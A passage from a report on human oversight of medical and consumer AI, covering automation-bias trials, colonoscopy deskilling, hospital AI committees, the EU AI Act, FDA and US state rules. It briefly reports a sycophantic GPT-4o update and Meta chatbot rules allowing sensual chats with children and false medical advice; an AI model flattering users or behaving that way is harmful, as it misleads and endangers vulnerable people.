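Another trial by Qazi's team has the same limitation. According to LUMS, all 58 physicians in the trial had 20 hours of training, which included how to recognise AI mistakes. Those who used GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those who used conventional online resources. Trained physicians can evidently benefit greatly from an AI system's advice and still be misled when it is wrong.

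Warnings shown while physicians are using AI may add to the benefit of training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings and colours from the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

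The trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case ratings. The ratings also depend on the other models detecting the error, which may be easier with a planted error than with a mistake that most language models tend to make.

### Evidence on learning to spot errors

Several authors recommend that clinicians practise handling AI errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, for example, suggests simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice, and a pause to reconsider whenever the AI's output conflicts with bedside findings. It does not test whether either method works.

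A lecture and a single practice case seem not to be enough training. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse reported more influence from the AI than those whose accuracy stayed the same, but they apparently could not tell whether that influence had helped. Hayden and colleagues suggest adding a discussion led by teaching staff. They had no comparison group without the lecture, so they could not measure its effect.

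Training can also make people too suspicious. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which trust collapsed after people saw an AI system make errors, even though its performance was within the expected range. Suppose the message tool rates 92 of 100 messages correctly, and a nurse catches four of the eight errors but wrongly changes two correct ratings, leaving six wrong. If training helps her catch six errors but makes her wrongly change nine correct ratings, 11 are wrong. That might still be worthwhile if her new mistakes only lead to some unnecessary phone calls, but the hospital would need to count both the errors she misses and the correct ratings she changes.

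A comparison of West Point cadets with the US public in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that resisting bad advice and accepting good advice are partly separate skills. Participants could revise an identification after seeing AI advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public, but they were no more likely to accept correct advice. The study did not test a training course, and the cadets may have differed from the public before they entered the academy.

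None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to different kinds of training or measured how long a benefit lasted. A hospital with enough staff could do both by giving half its nurses a general course and the other half the same course plus error practice. It could then test everyone on the same mixture of right and wrong ratings, immediately and three months later, with new messages each time. Until someone does this, hospitals have little basis for deciding how often to repeat training, apart from repeating the system-specific part whenever the system changes.

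### The colonoscopy study

Deskilling is the loss of ability to do a task unaided after relying on AI for it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling at four centres in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and can remove adenomas, growths that may become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to be better protected against bowel cancer.

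In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected polyps on the screen. Because the centres were in a randomised trial, the tool switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the tool arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

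The share of unaided colonoscopies in which doctors found adenomas or cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

The study was observational and compared doctors' results before and after the tool arrived. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each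 inspection took. The additional patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods.

Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which would happen if their earlier rates had been high by luck and then returned to normal (regression to the mean).

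The results with AI switched on also leave room for doubt. The detection rate in those procedures was 25.3%, higher than the unaided rate in the same months but lower than the 28.4% recorded before AI arrived. If the tool helps doctors find adenomas, as randomised trials suggest, the rate with AI should have been above the earlier level unless something else had changed. Perhaps the patients or the workload were different, or the doctors had lost more skill than the tool could replace. Chance could also explain the drop from the earlier rate.

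Budzyń and colleagues point out that deskilling, if it is real, would also distort trials that compare AI-assisted with unaided colonoscopy. If using AI on some days made doctors worse on days without it, such a trial would exaggerate the tool's benefit.

### Later studies of unaided detection

A prospective trial in Norway did not find deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

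| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate showed a statistically significant change from its starting level.

This is reassuring, but the Norwegian doctors in this trial had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the tool is gone. Even temporary deskilling would be a problem for a hospital that uses AI every day and loses it for an afternoon.

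The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. For the seven less experienced doctors, about 17 months passed on average between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

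Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and others, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. The study lasted three years, so ordinary learning could again have hidden a loss of skill. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore plausible but unproven. The evidence justifies checking doctors' unaided performance, but not withdrawing a tool that helps them.

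### Ways to preserve skill

The most obvious remedy is regular work without AI. The Polish centres were already doing this in the second period, when 648 of the 1,382 procedures (47%) were unaided. If deskilling caused the fall in detection, working without the tool almost half the time did not prevent it. The study provides little evidence on whether unaided work protects skill if something else caused the fall. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study compared different amounts of unaided work, so a rule such as "one day a week without AI" would be a guess.

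Unaided work has another use, which is to show whether skill is declining. However, real cases reveal this slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, the number of unaided colonoscopies a department would need in each period is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ 0.06² = about 820

A single doctor might take years to do that many. A fixed set of recorded cases with known answers would be quicker, because differences between patients would no longer obscure changes in the doctor's performance. It could test whether doctors recognise a polyp, though not how carefully they move the camera.

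Downtime drills prepare a whole team to work without a system by having staff practise as if it had failed. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* that surgical teams rehearse the loss of navigation, corrupted data, incorrect prompts, device failure and disagreement between the algorithm and the surgeon's findings. They also want training programmes to measure what surgeons can do unaided, although they stress that nobody has yet established that AI erodes manual skill in cardiac surgery.

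Velicki and colleagues cite randomised trials, from before the current generation of AI, in which practice on a simulator improved performance in the operating room. Those trials did not test whether occasional drills preserve skill in people who use AI every day. Even if drills do not preserve skill, a hospital that ran one by switching off the message tool for a morning, with extra nurses on duty to protect patients, would still learn whether its normal staff could have coped with the queue.

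Trainees may never acquire a skill in the first place if the AI always supplies it. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice, but scored 17% worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. Velicki and colleagues argue that the critical test of training is whether performance lasts once the guidance is removed. A hospital could therefore ask trainees to reach a set standard unaided before they use an AI tool routinely. This seems sensible, but it is also untested.

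### Training company staff and educating users

A company that offers a chatbot to the public can have its moderators and safety staff practise on old conversations that the safety classifier misjudged, such as one in which a user described self-harm in a private code. Engineers need examples of faults that testing missed, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which shows that users may like a harmful change and that a tester's vague unease deserves investigation.

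The company can require its staff to take this training, test whether it worked and repeat it when the model changes, but it has no such control over users. It can advise them to check important answers, but many will not read the advice, and some will be ill or distressed when they need it. Suppose a fault causes the model to give dangerous advice to 30,000 people a week, and good user education leads a third of them to check it elsewhere. The other 20,000 remain exposed, whereas an engineer who corrects the fault protects everyone who asks afterwards.

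The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Verifying health advice takes much more effort than correcting a label, and a warning to do so may have the least effect on the enthusiasts who use chatbots most.

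Warnings could at least be more informative. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a benchmark score of 85% may mean little to an ordinary user, and proposes simple summaries of how well a system is likely to perform. A company might say that its chatbot explains laboratory results well but often gets children's doses wrong. The traffic lights in Qazi's trial warned about individual answers, which helped physicians because they knew enough to work out a better answer. A member of the public who sees a red light may know only that something is wrong, so the warning should also say where to get help.

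Teaching people to use chatbots critically can change their behaviour, at least briefly. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, at a French school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models fail, where they practised evaluating answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out important information.

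Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better final scores. Pupils' own accounts of their knowledge and habits did not reliably predict their behaviour, so an organisation that wants to know whether a course has worked should watch people do the task.

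The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The study also cannot show whether the effect lasted beyond two days or would apply to an adult with chest pain at home. Even so, a two-hour class with practice engages people more than a line of small print does, and schools are better placed than chatbot companies to offer one.

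Users may also lose skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that people judged misinformation more accurately while a chatbot helped them, but that their accuracy on items they judged alone after using it declined steadily over four weeks. Tiredness within each session may explain part of this decline. If the loss of skill is real, people who depend on a chatbot to tell true from false may become less able to notice when the chatbot itself is wrong, and a company cannot require them to take refresher training.

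## Compliance review inside the organisation and under law

In a compliance review, people who do not run the AI system check, before launch and at intervals afterwards, whether it meets the organisation's own rules and the law. Their review protects patients and users only if they can also stop the system. It should also make it harder for a busy organisation to quietly drop silent trials, seeded test cases and error practice, which all take staff away from other work.

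### One tool before a hospital's AI committee

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, divide this work into ten steps shared among a hospital's IT, legal, clinical and ethics departments. The invented hospital uses a shorter process for its message tool. Its AI committee is chaired by a senior doctor and has members from nursing, IT, data protection, the legal department and a patients' group.

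The head of the nursing service fills in an application form that covers what the tool does, which patients it serves, who supplies it, which language model it runs on and where the messages go. The committee adds the tool to an inventory of the hospital's AI systems, a step that Dennstädt and colleagues class as mandatory. The inventory is hard to keep complete because a new AI feature can arrive in a routine update without anyone applying for it. Most US hospitals with predictive models get them from their electronic records supplier.

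Next, the committee assigns a risk class to each of the tool's two functions. It rates urgency ranking high-risk, because a wrong ranking can delay treatment for a heart attack, and reply drafting medium-risk, because a nurse reads every draft. The risk class determines how much evidence the committee wants. For urgency ranking, it asks for the results of the silent trial, the baseline error rate of 8% and separate figures for patients who write in a second language. The trial included only 30 messages from such patients, so the committee sends the application back for another month of data.

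It then approves the tool for adults only, on condition that nurses approve every reply and follow the chest pain protocol, and that the supplier gives them 30 days' notice of any new model. It names a senior nurse as the tool's owner, who may suspend it without waiting for a meeting.

The approval expires after 12 months, so the owner has to show that the tool is still worth using. Otherwise, anyone who doubted the tool would have to persuade the committee to withdraw something the department had come to depend on. At renewal, the committee reviews the control chart, overrides, seeded test results and incident reports, and asks whether the nurses could still manage without the tool. A new model version or an unexplained alarm brings the review forward.

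The committee can therefore block the launch by refusing approval. The data protection officer can also veto the tool on data protection grounds, and the head of IT security can veto it on security grounds. The chief medical officer may overrule the committee, but only in writing and with reasons.

The committee's time is limited too. Suppose the hospital has 60 AI tools, reviews each one every year and receives three new applications a month. A monthly two-hour meeting would have eight items, with 15 minutes for each. If 45 of the tools are low-risk and need review only every three years, the meeting would have five or six items, with about 22 minutes for each. That is still too short for a tool that helps decide which patients wait, so it would be better for one member to review the low-risk tools alone.

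### Launch review in a consumer company

Unlike a hospital committee, which reviews products sold by others, a chatbot company reviews its own product. Suppose the company wants its chatbot to ask users about their mood every day and remember the answers. Its legal staff work out whether this would make the chatbot a medical device, a companion or a form of therapy, and whether children will use it. Policy staff write the rules for what the chatbot may say. Safety staff run test conversations, including some that simulate weeks of use, because growing dependence would not show in a single chat.

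Each team can delay the launch, but the head of product can appeal to the chief executive. Only the chief executive, who also answers to investors for the company's growth, can block the launch permanently. OpenAI launched GPT-4o even though its expert testers had doubts, which showed that a right to object may achieve little without the power to block a launch. A company could give its head of safety a veto that only the board can lift, and require the board to record its reasons for lifting it.

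The company also has less time to correct a bad decision, because a new chatbot feature can reach millions of people in a day, while the hospital's mistake would affect only its own patients.

### How Meta's reviewers approved harmful rules

Review by several departments can fail even when all of them take part. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on Meta's internal *GenAI: Content Risk Standards* in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*. The document, more than 200 pages long, told the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots which answers to treat as acceptable.

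Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child, produce false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The company's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romantic conversations with children, which it said were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. It also acknowledged that it had enforced its rules inconsistently.

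The document did not show how often the chatbots gave such answers, and it stated that the answers it allowed were not necessarily desirable. But it set the standard by which people would judge the chatbots, and a wrong standard undermines every control that depends on it. A contractor who marked a flirtatious reply to a 13-year-old as unacceptable would have gone against the rules. If Meta had seeded such a reply as a test, a contractor who let it pass would have been marked correct.

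Reuters did not establish why the reviewers agreed. Each department may have checked only its own subject, or assumed that another had considered children's safety. Whatever the reason, another internal approval would probably not have helped much. The company corrected the rules after an outsider read them and asked about them. A company could arrange outside scrutiny in advance by publishing its content rules and having child psychologists, doctors and parents review them.

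### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Laws can require controls that an organisation would otherwise skip. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's rule on human oversight. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must enable the people whom the deployer assigns to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
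- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

These requirements match two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose fairly well. Understanding the system and interpreting its output provide knowledge of the risk, and the override and stop button provide power over it. The match with self-control is weaker, because knowing about automation bias does not keep a person alert. Article 14 does not address intentions, so a provider could comply even if the system's users have a daily quota that discourages overrides.

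*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of the bias, but deployers control many of its causes, such as workload and targets. Awareness may also not be enough to prevent it. The physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of training in evaluating AI answers critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

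Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a second person's check only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, so it does not require one when a system reads a scan for cancer. For remote identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not define "support", which could cover several of the problems described earlier, including reviewers with too little time. The hospital must also monitor the system and report serious incidents immediately. If it has reason to think the system presents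 a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a breast screening tool, because a missed cancer may not appear until the next screening round. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not find out what the tool had shown the radiologist.

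Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale, following a written plan to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Some of those data will come from deployers, so the provider could recognise a pattern of errors even if each hospital sees only a few.

Most of these duties do not apply to a general chatbot, and the Act requires the most human oversight where a professional is already present. Dennstädt and colleagues place a chatbot that gives general health information in the Act's limited-risk group, where the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The Act's definition of a deployer covers only professional use, so a person asking about chest pain at home is not a deployer. The same language model can move into the high-risk group if a company gives it a medical purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains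 that a model that does administrative work may be subject only to transparency rules, but can become regulated medical software when it gives advice about a specific patient.

### What applies in December 2026

Dennstädt and colleagues published their guide in June 2026 and told hospitals to prepare for an August deadline. They cited a study for the European Commission in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and moved that deadline by postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and that keeping the date would have raised costs without justification.

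The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for the rules on AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

| Rule | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
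| Article 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26, deployers' duties | Deployers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 50, transparency | Providers and deployers of chatbots and some other systems | Applies since August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for older systems to mark synthetic content |
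| Article 72, monitoring after sale | Providers of high-risk systems | Little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply |

The hypothetical message tool could fall under either date. Annex III includes systems that triage patients in emergency care, while software that rates a patient's symptoms may also be a medical device. Planning for the earlier date would be prudent until the hospital and its supplier have settled which one applies.

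Some tools may escape the high-risk rules for much longer. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, this exemption covers the type and model, so a company that sold one unit before the date can keep selling identical units. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption means hospitals don't have to replace working tools immediately, but it continues even if a tool deteriorates for reasons other than a design change, such as the hospital buying a new scanner. It may also give suppliers a reason to postpone useful redesigns.

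The Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but rewrote Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The stated reason is that the stricter duty burdened smaller businesses. A hospital could probably comply by providing an online course, even if the course didn't help its nurses recognise more errors. For high-risk tools, Article 26's stronger requirement for trained overseers will eventually partly make up for this weaker duty.

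The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan under Article 72. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Suppliers can adapt their plans to their products, but a hospital that buys from ten suppliers may have to compare ten different formats.

Enforcement has become stronger for large chatbot companies. The Commission's AI Office is now, with some exceptions, the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, order access to a system, appoint independent auditors and impose fines. But it can enforce only the duties that apply to a given product, and for most consumer chatbots those duties do not include human oversight.

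The rules for medical devices may change again before they take effect. Where device law already gives equal protection, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit some requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26. MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements entirely into device law, but that the Council's preference for parallel rules prevailed.

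In a separate reform of device law, the Commission has proposed removing medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless it later adds specific ones back, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, and manufacturers save money without them. If the proposal became law as drafted, device law would still require manufacturers to monitor their products, but a hospital's duties under Article 26 would no longer apply automatically to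 most of its diagnostic AI.

### Which health tools the FDA regulates

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some health software from that definition, including tools that encourage a healthy lifestyle without any connection to disease, and some decision support for clinicians. To qualify as excluded decision support, software must:

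- not analyse medical images or signals
- work with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines
- advise a health professional, not a patient
- let the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software

A tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans is therefore a device, while a program that suggests a drug from the patient's record and displays the relevant guideline may not be. The message tool is harder to classify, because a hurried nurse may have little to rely on except its rating.

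The last condition assumes that a professional who can check the advice will do so. The experiments on automation bias make that doubtful, because radiologists who could see the whole mammogram still followed wrong suggestions. Software that is exempt from FDA review on this ground needs more checking by the hospital, since nobody else may have tested whether clinicians notice its errors.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions and narrowed its oversight. It now generally does not enforce device rules against decision support software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Earlier guidance expected a list of options.

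Consumer products cannot use the decision-support exclusion, because they advise patients. Their makers can avoid device rules by presenting them as wellness products or general information services. An app that offers to help people relax is usually outside FDA review, but the same app would probably be a device if its maker claimed it treated depression. Its status depends more on the maker's claims than on how people use it, so a wellness app can avoid review even when people in crisis use it. By November 2025, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health, so the generative AI products people were using for support had reached them without FDA review.

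### State rules for chatbots and AI therapy

Several US states have legislated where federal device law does not apply. The table summarises five laws as enacted in 2025. All had taken effect by 1 January 2026, except California's reporting duty, which starts in July 2027.

| State | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 243) | Companion chatbots need a published crisis protocol. Operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours, and report yearly on crisis referrals. | People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
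| New York (General Business Law, Article 47) | AI companions need a crisis protocol, and must tell users at the start and every three hours that they are not human. | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Illinois (HB 1806) | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations. | Up to $10,000 per violation |
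| Nevada (AB 406) | Companies may not offer AI as a provider of professional mental health care. Professionals may use it for administrative work. | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Utah (HB 452) | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI. Companies may not sell users' health information, and the law limits advertising. | Up to $2,500 per violation |

California and New York accept that people will confide in chatbots, and they regulate what happens in a crisis. Both require a protocol but not a human reviewer, so a company can comply by sending an automatic message that refers the user to a crisis line. California's yearly reports will at least show how often companies refer users to help, but not how many people in danger the software missed.

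Illinois and Nevada try to keep AI out of the therapist's role, which protects people from products that pose as clinicians. But Illinois might treat clients' conversations with Grow Therapy's coach as therapeutic and forbid them, even though a therapist can read them. A general chatbot that makes no claim to provide therapy could still discuss the same problems with the same person without a therapist knowing.

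Utah regulates mental health chatbots without banning them. A company has a legal defence against some claims if it files a written policy with the state and follows it. The policy must describe, among other things, how licensed professionals helped develop the chatbot and how the company tests it. The defence gives companies a reason to prepare, but its effectiveness depends on the state's willingness to check that they follow their policies.

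The future of state AI laws is uncertain. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so companies still have to comply with each one unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

### Accreditation and the White House accord

Organisations can also accept review that no law requires. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. It is voluntary, but the Joint Commission also inspects the hospitals it accredits.

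URAC, another US accreditation body, launched a healthcare AI accreditation programme in the same month, with separate tracks for developers and for organisations that use AI. The separation makes sense because a clinic may have no plan for handling wrong answers from a model, even if the developer tested it thoroughly. Both schemes are too new for anyone to know whether patients are safer in organisations that follow them. The first organisations to volunteer may already have been careful, which would make later comparisons hard to interpret.

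The largest AI companies have accepted a different form of voluntary review. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that they have until 31 December to do so, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

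The accord could help users of health chatbots if those standards cover matters such as content rules and crisis alerts. Meta's reviewers already included lawyers, policy staff and an ethicist, so a new internal team will make a difference only if it can stop a launch. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would be more likely to face embarrassment than a fine.

### Institutionalised distrust

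In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute assumes that human overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Laux argues that democracies have long faced the same problem with officials and have dealt with it by building distrust into their institutions. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this tradition. The examples below apply them to the invented hospital and company.

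- **Justification.** The hospital has to give reasons for its oversight arrangement, including why it expects a nurse's check to improve on the tool's rating.
- **Periodical mandates.** Reviewers and committee members serve for fixed terms, so that nobody becomes too attached to a tool they approved.
- **Collective decisions.** More than one person decides on a launch or a serious case.
- **Limited competence of institutions.** No single body writes the rules, applies them and judges the results. The company's policy team would not audit its own content standards.
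- **Justiciability and accountability.** A patient or user can challenge a decision before someone independent, and the people who made it have to answer for it.
- **Transparency.** Outsiders can see how oversight works and how well it performs.

Collective approval of Meta's content standards did not prevent the failure. The process appears to have lacked transparency and a separate body to judge the result. These three safeguards therefore seem to work best together, since colleagues with the same employer and the same information can easily make the same mistake.

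Laux's argument is normative, and no experiment has compared organisations that follow all six principles with others that do not. Some of the principles have drawbacks. Fixed terms remove experienced reviewers, and collective decisions take time that a suicidal user may not have. Reviewers who feel constantly distrusted may also hide their mistakes. An organisation can reduce this risk by checking for problems in the working arrangements, such as a workload too heavy for careful review, before it looks for a careless individual.

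### Documents and safety

Critics doubt that this review makes people safer. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Act relies on human oversight to reduce risk without evidence that it works. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once someone is checking the AI.

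Human reviewers do catch some AI errors. Experienced readers caught some of the cancers that a commercial mammography tool had missed, and Grow Therapy's clinicians found faults in its coach. But the same readers had caught far more of those cancers without the tool. A law that requires a reviewer therefore does not ensure that the reviewer notices errors, and a hospital that recorded "a radiologist reviews every image" would have described its safeguard accurately but greatly overestimated its effectiveness.

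The charge that compliance produces documents more than safety has some support. Meta's standards filled more than 200 pages. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes a set of auditable documents for each stage of a system's life, from classification to change control, and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme in practice. In the two deployments that researchers assessed with a readiness checklist, procurement paperwork was more complete than local validation. That pattern may be common, because an inspector can ask for a contract more easily than for proof that nurses notice errors.

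Most of the controls described so far need documents to work. A hospital cannot recognise a rising error rate without a recorded baseline, or trace a fault to an update without a record of versions. A written duty to suspend a dangerous system also helps a nurse who wants to switch it off against a manager's wishes. Documents do harm when they take time that staff need for the work they describe, or when reviewers accept them as proof that the work happens.

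A compliance reviewer can find gaps between policy and practice by checking cases as well as policies. Suppose a hospital's protocol requires a nurse to phone any patient who mentions chest pain in a message within 15 minutes. The hospital would look fully compliant to a reviewer who read only the protocol, but a reviewer who also checked the times for 50 such messages, drawn at random, might find that nurses phoned within 15 minutes in only 38 cases, or 76%. The 95% interval runs from about 63% to 86%, so even this small check, which might take an afternoon, would show that the hospital often breaks its own rule.

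The chatbot company could run the same check on its crisis alerts. But only the company has the conversations and response times, so an outsider could repeat the check only with its permission or a legal power to demand the records.

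## Advice and assessment from outside experts

A company that lets outside experts check its work also decides what they see and what they may publish. These decisions can matter more than the experts' qualifications. An eminent psychiatrist who reads ten conversations the company picked will probably find fewer faults than a junior auditor who can search every conversation.

### Four roles

Outside experts do four jobs. Advisers comment on plans and policies. Specialists write ideal responses or grade the system's responses. Testers try to make the system fail. Assessors inspect the organisation, including its records and staff. The table gives typical contract terms, though these vary.

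| Role | What they see | Who pays | Can they publish? | Must anyone act on their findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | What the organisation presents to them | Usually the organisation | Only as far as their agreement allows | No |
| Specialist | Selected prompts and responses | Usually the organisation | The organisation usually publishes a summary | No, but their grades may shape the system's training |
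| Tester | The product or an early version of it | The organisation, or a public body | Often only through the organisation's launch report | Only if the organisation has made the test a condition of launch |
| Assessor | Internal documents, unreleased models and staff | Varies, and some take no fee | Yes, after the organisation has removed confidential details | Rarely, though some can take a concern to the board |

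When a company announces that it "worked with psychiatrists", the psychiatrists might have discussed principles for an hour or graded a thousand AI replies.

Of the ways large AI companies use outside experts, testing before launch has the longest history. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside laboratories apply their own methods to early versions of its models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers, and said it had given outside assessors both early and near-final versions of its o3 model. For GPT-5, the tests covered dangers such as deception, long periods of independent action and help with laboratory work. Clinicians are still needed to assess whether ChatGPT gives sound advice on chest pain, because such tests reveal little about this.

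### Clinicians who write and grade ChatGPT's responses

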